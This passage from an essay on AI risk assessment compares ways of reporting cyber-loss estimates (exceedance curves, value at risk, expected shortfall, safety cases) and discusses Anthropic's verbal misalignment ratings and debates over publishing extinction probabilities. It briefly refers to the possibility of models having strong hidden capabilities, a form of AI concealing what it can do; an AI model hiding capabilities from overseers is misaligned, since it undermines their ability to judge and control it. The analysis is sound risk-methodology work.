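Campos and colleagues are less clear about the form of the tolerance. They describe it as probability times severity, but their template sets a maximum chance of a given amount of damage. These limits differ because a frequent moderate loss and a rare ruinous one can have the same product. The template is better. It sets one point on the exceedance curve, and setting several would be better still.

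### Choosing how to report the result

Matrices are appealing mostly because they fit on one slide. A matrix works as an index to the assessment if each cell links to the numbers behind it. An exceedance curve shows far more, because a reader can pick the loss that would ruin a particular firm and read off the yearly chance of exceeding it. In its study of nine cyberattack scenarios, the SaferAI team notes that decision-makers may prefer the chance of exceeding a given loss to an expected loss. But a single smooth curve looks equally reliable along its whole length, even though the far end may rest on a guess about the tail index. Plotting high, central and low curves shows this uncertainty.

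Some readers want one number for the tail of the loss distribution. Ziosi and colleagues mention two such measures. Value at risk is the loss that a firm exceeds in, say, 1% of years. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in those worst years. If no firm suffers two attacks in a year, value at risk for one firm in the invented sector rises from $0.53 million to $1.73 million, and expected shortfall rises from $1.6 million to $5.2 million.

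Expected shortfall is a better measure of rare disasters than value at risk. If a shared-flaw year has a 0.9% chance and costs the sector $500 million, value at risk excludes it because it falls just outside the 1% cut-off. Expected shortfall is about $450 million.

But expected shortfall can also stay the same when the likelihood changes. At a yearly chance of 1%, the worst 1% of years are all shared-flaw years, and expected shortfall is $500 million. It doubles to $1 billion if AI doubles the damage, but doesn't change if AI doubles the chance to 2%, because the worst 1% of years still cost $500 million each. An assessor should therefore report the yearly chance alongside expected shortfall.

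Expected shortfall is also sensitive to the tail index, a. Under the Pareto formula, it is a/(a − 1) times value at risk. That is 3 times for the invented sector's index of 1.5 and 11 times for an index of 1.1, and expected shortfall is infinite for an index of 1 or less. Both central estimates from real financial losses were below 1, so an assessor who used them would have to cap the largest possible loss, and their choice of cap would largely determine the answer.

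Scenarios are useful for dangers whose likelihood nobody can yet estimate. For example, a firm can use one to test whether it could keep running if its main AI supplier failed for a week. But without likelihoods, the firm can't tell which scenario deserves the most money.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Wisakanto and colleagues see it as a complement to their method, which assesses how risky a system is. Unlike a curve, a safety case can show why a developer believes its safeguards work. Its weakness is that its claims may depend on one another. Anthropic's August report, which is close to a safety case in form, relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one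 were false.

For a firm, the best combination is probably the before-and-after table, an exceedance curve and a few shared-flaw scenarios. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs a safety case, because that decision depends heavily on whether the safeguards work.

### Formulas without numbers in developers' reports

Anthropic's August report also shows how far a developer can go towards quantifying risk without publishing a probability. It defines misalignment risk as expected catastrophic harm after safeguards, and divides each part of it into three factors:

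risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm that safeguards do not prevent

This keeps likelihood and severity separate, but Anthropic rates the results in words such as "low" and "very low". Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the terms.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for changing the rating in response to evidence. But a reader can't tell whether the company thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold, or whether the incidents made a catastrophe seem more likely or more severe.

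Verbal ratings are also hard to check. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that it did not adequately support its rating of "very low". METR could criticise the reasoning, but neither METR nor Anthropic could say what observation would have proved the rating wrong.

### Whether numbers mislead

The main objection to publishing probabilities is that they imply knowledge nobody has. Gold (2026) wrote *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* in response to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Gold points out that nobody has observed such an event and that no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has given a figure of 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just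 making a wild guess".

Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why this can mislead even when the speaker is sincere. People mostly see probabilities in weather forecasts, polls and surgery odds, so they assume that an expert's number comes from a well-understood procedure. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed the number.

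An assessor can also choose numbers that produce the answer they want. Someone who wants to report no change in the invented sector can pick the low end of all four ranges. Each choice is defensible alone, and together they give $21 million, almost exactly the old figure.

However, a matrix relies on the same guesses about attackers and damage without stating them. An assessor who puts a firm in a cell is claiming that its expected loss lies within that cell's range, and can steer the result just as easily by picking the more convenient band. With numbers, a reviewer can at least see that all four estimates are at the bottom of their ranges.

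This reply works well for the ransomware estimate, where claims data can correct the factors, but less well for extinction. A bare "10%" has no factors to inspect and carries the false authority that Valentine describes. For unprecedented events, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend giving broad bands and the reasoning behind them, which they argue is still better than only calling a danger "plausible". That seems right, although a band can be as wrong as a point estimate. Researchers also haven't settled what rigorous modelling should look like, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the open questions, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts.

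An assessor can make the total harder to steer in two ways. The first is to fix the range for each factor, and record who supplied it, before anyone calculates the total. The second is to publish how far the total moves when each factor goes from the bottom of its range to the top, so that a reader who distrusts one estimate can see how much depends on it. In the invented sector, moving any one factor across its range raises the total from $72 million to $162 million.
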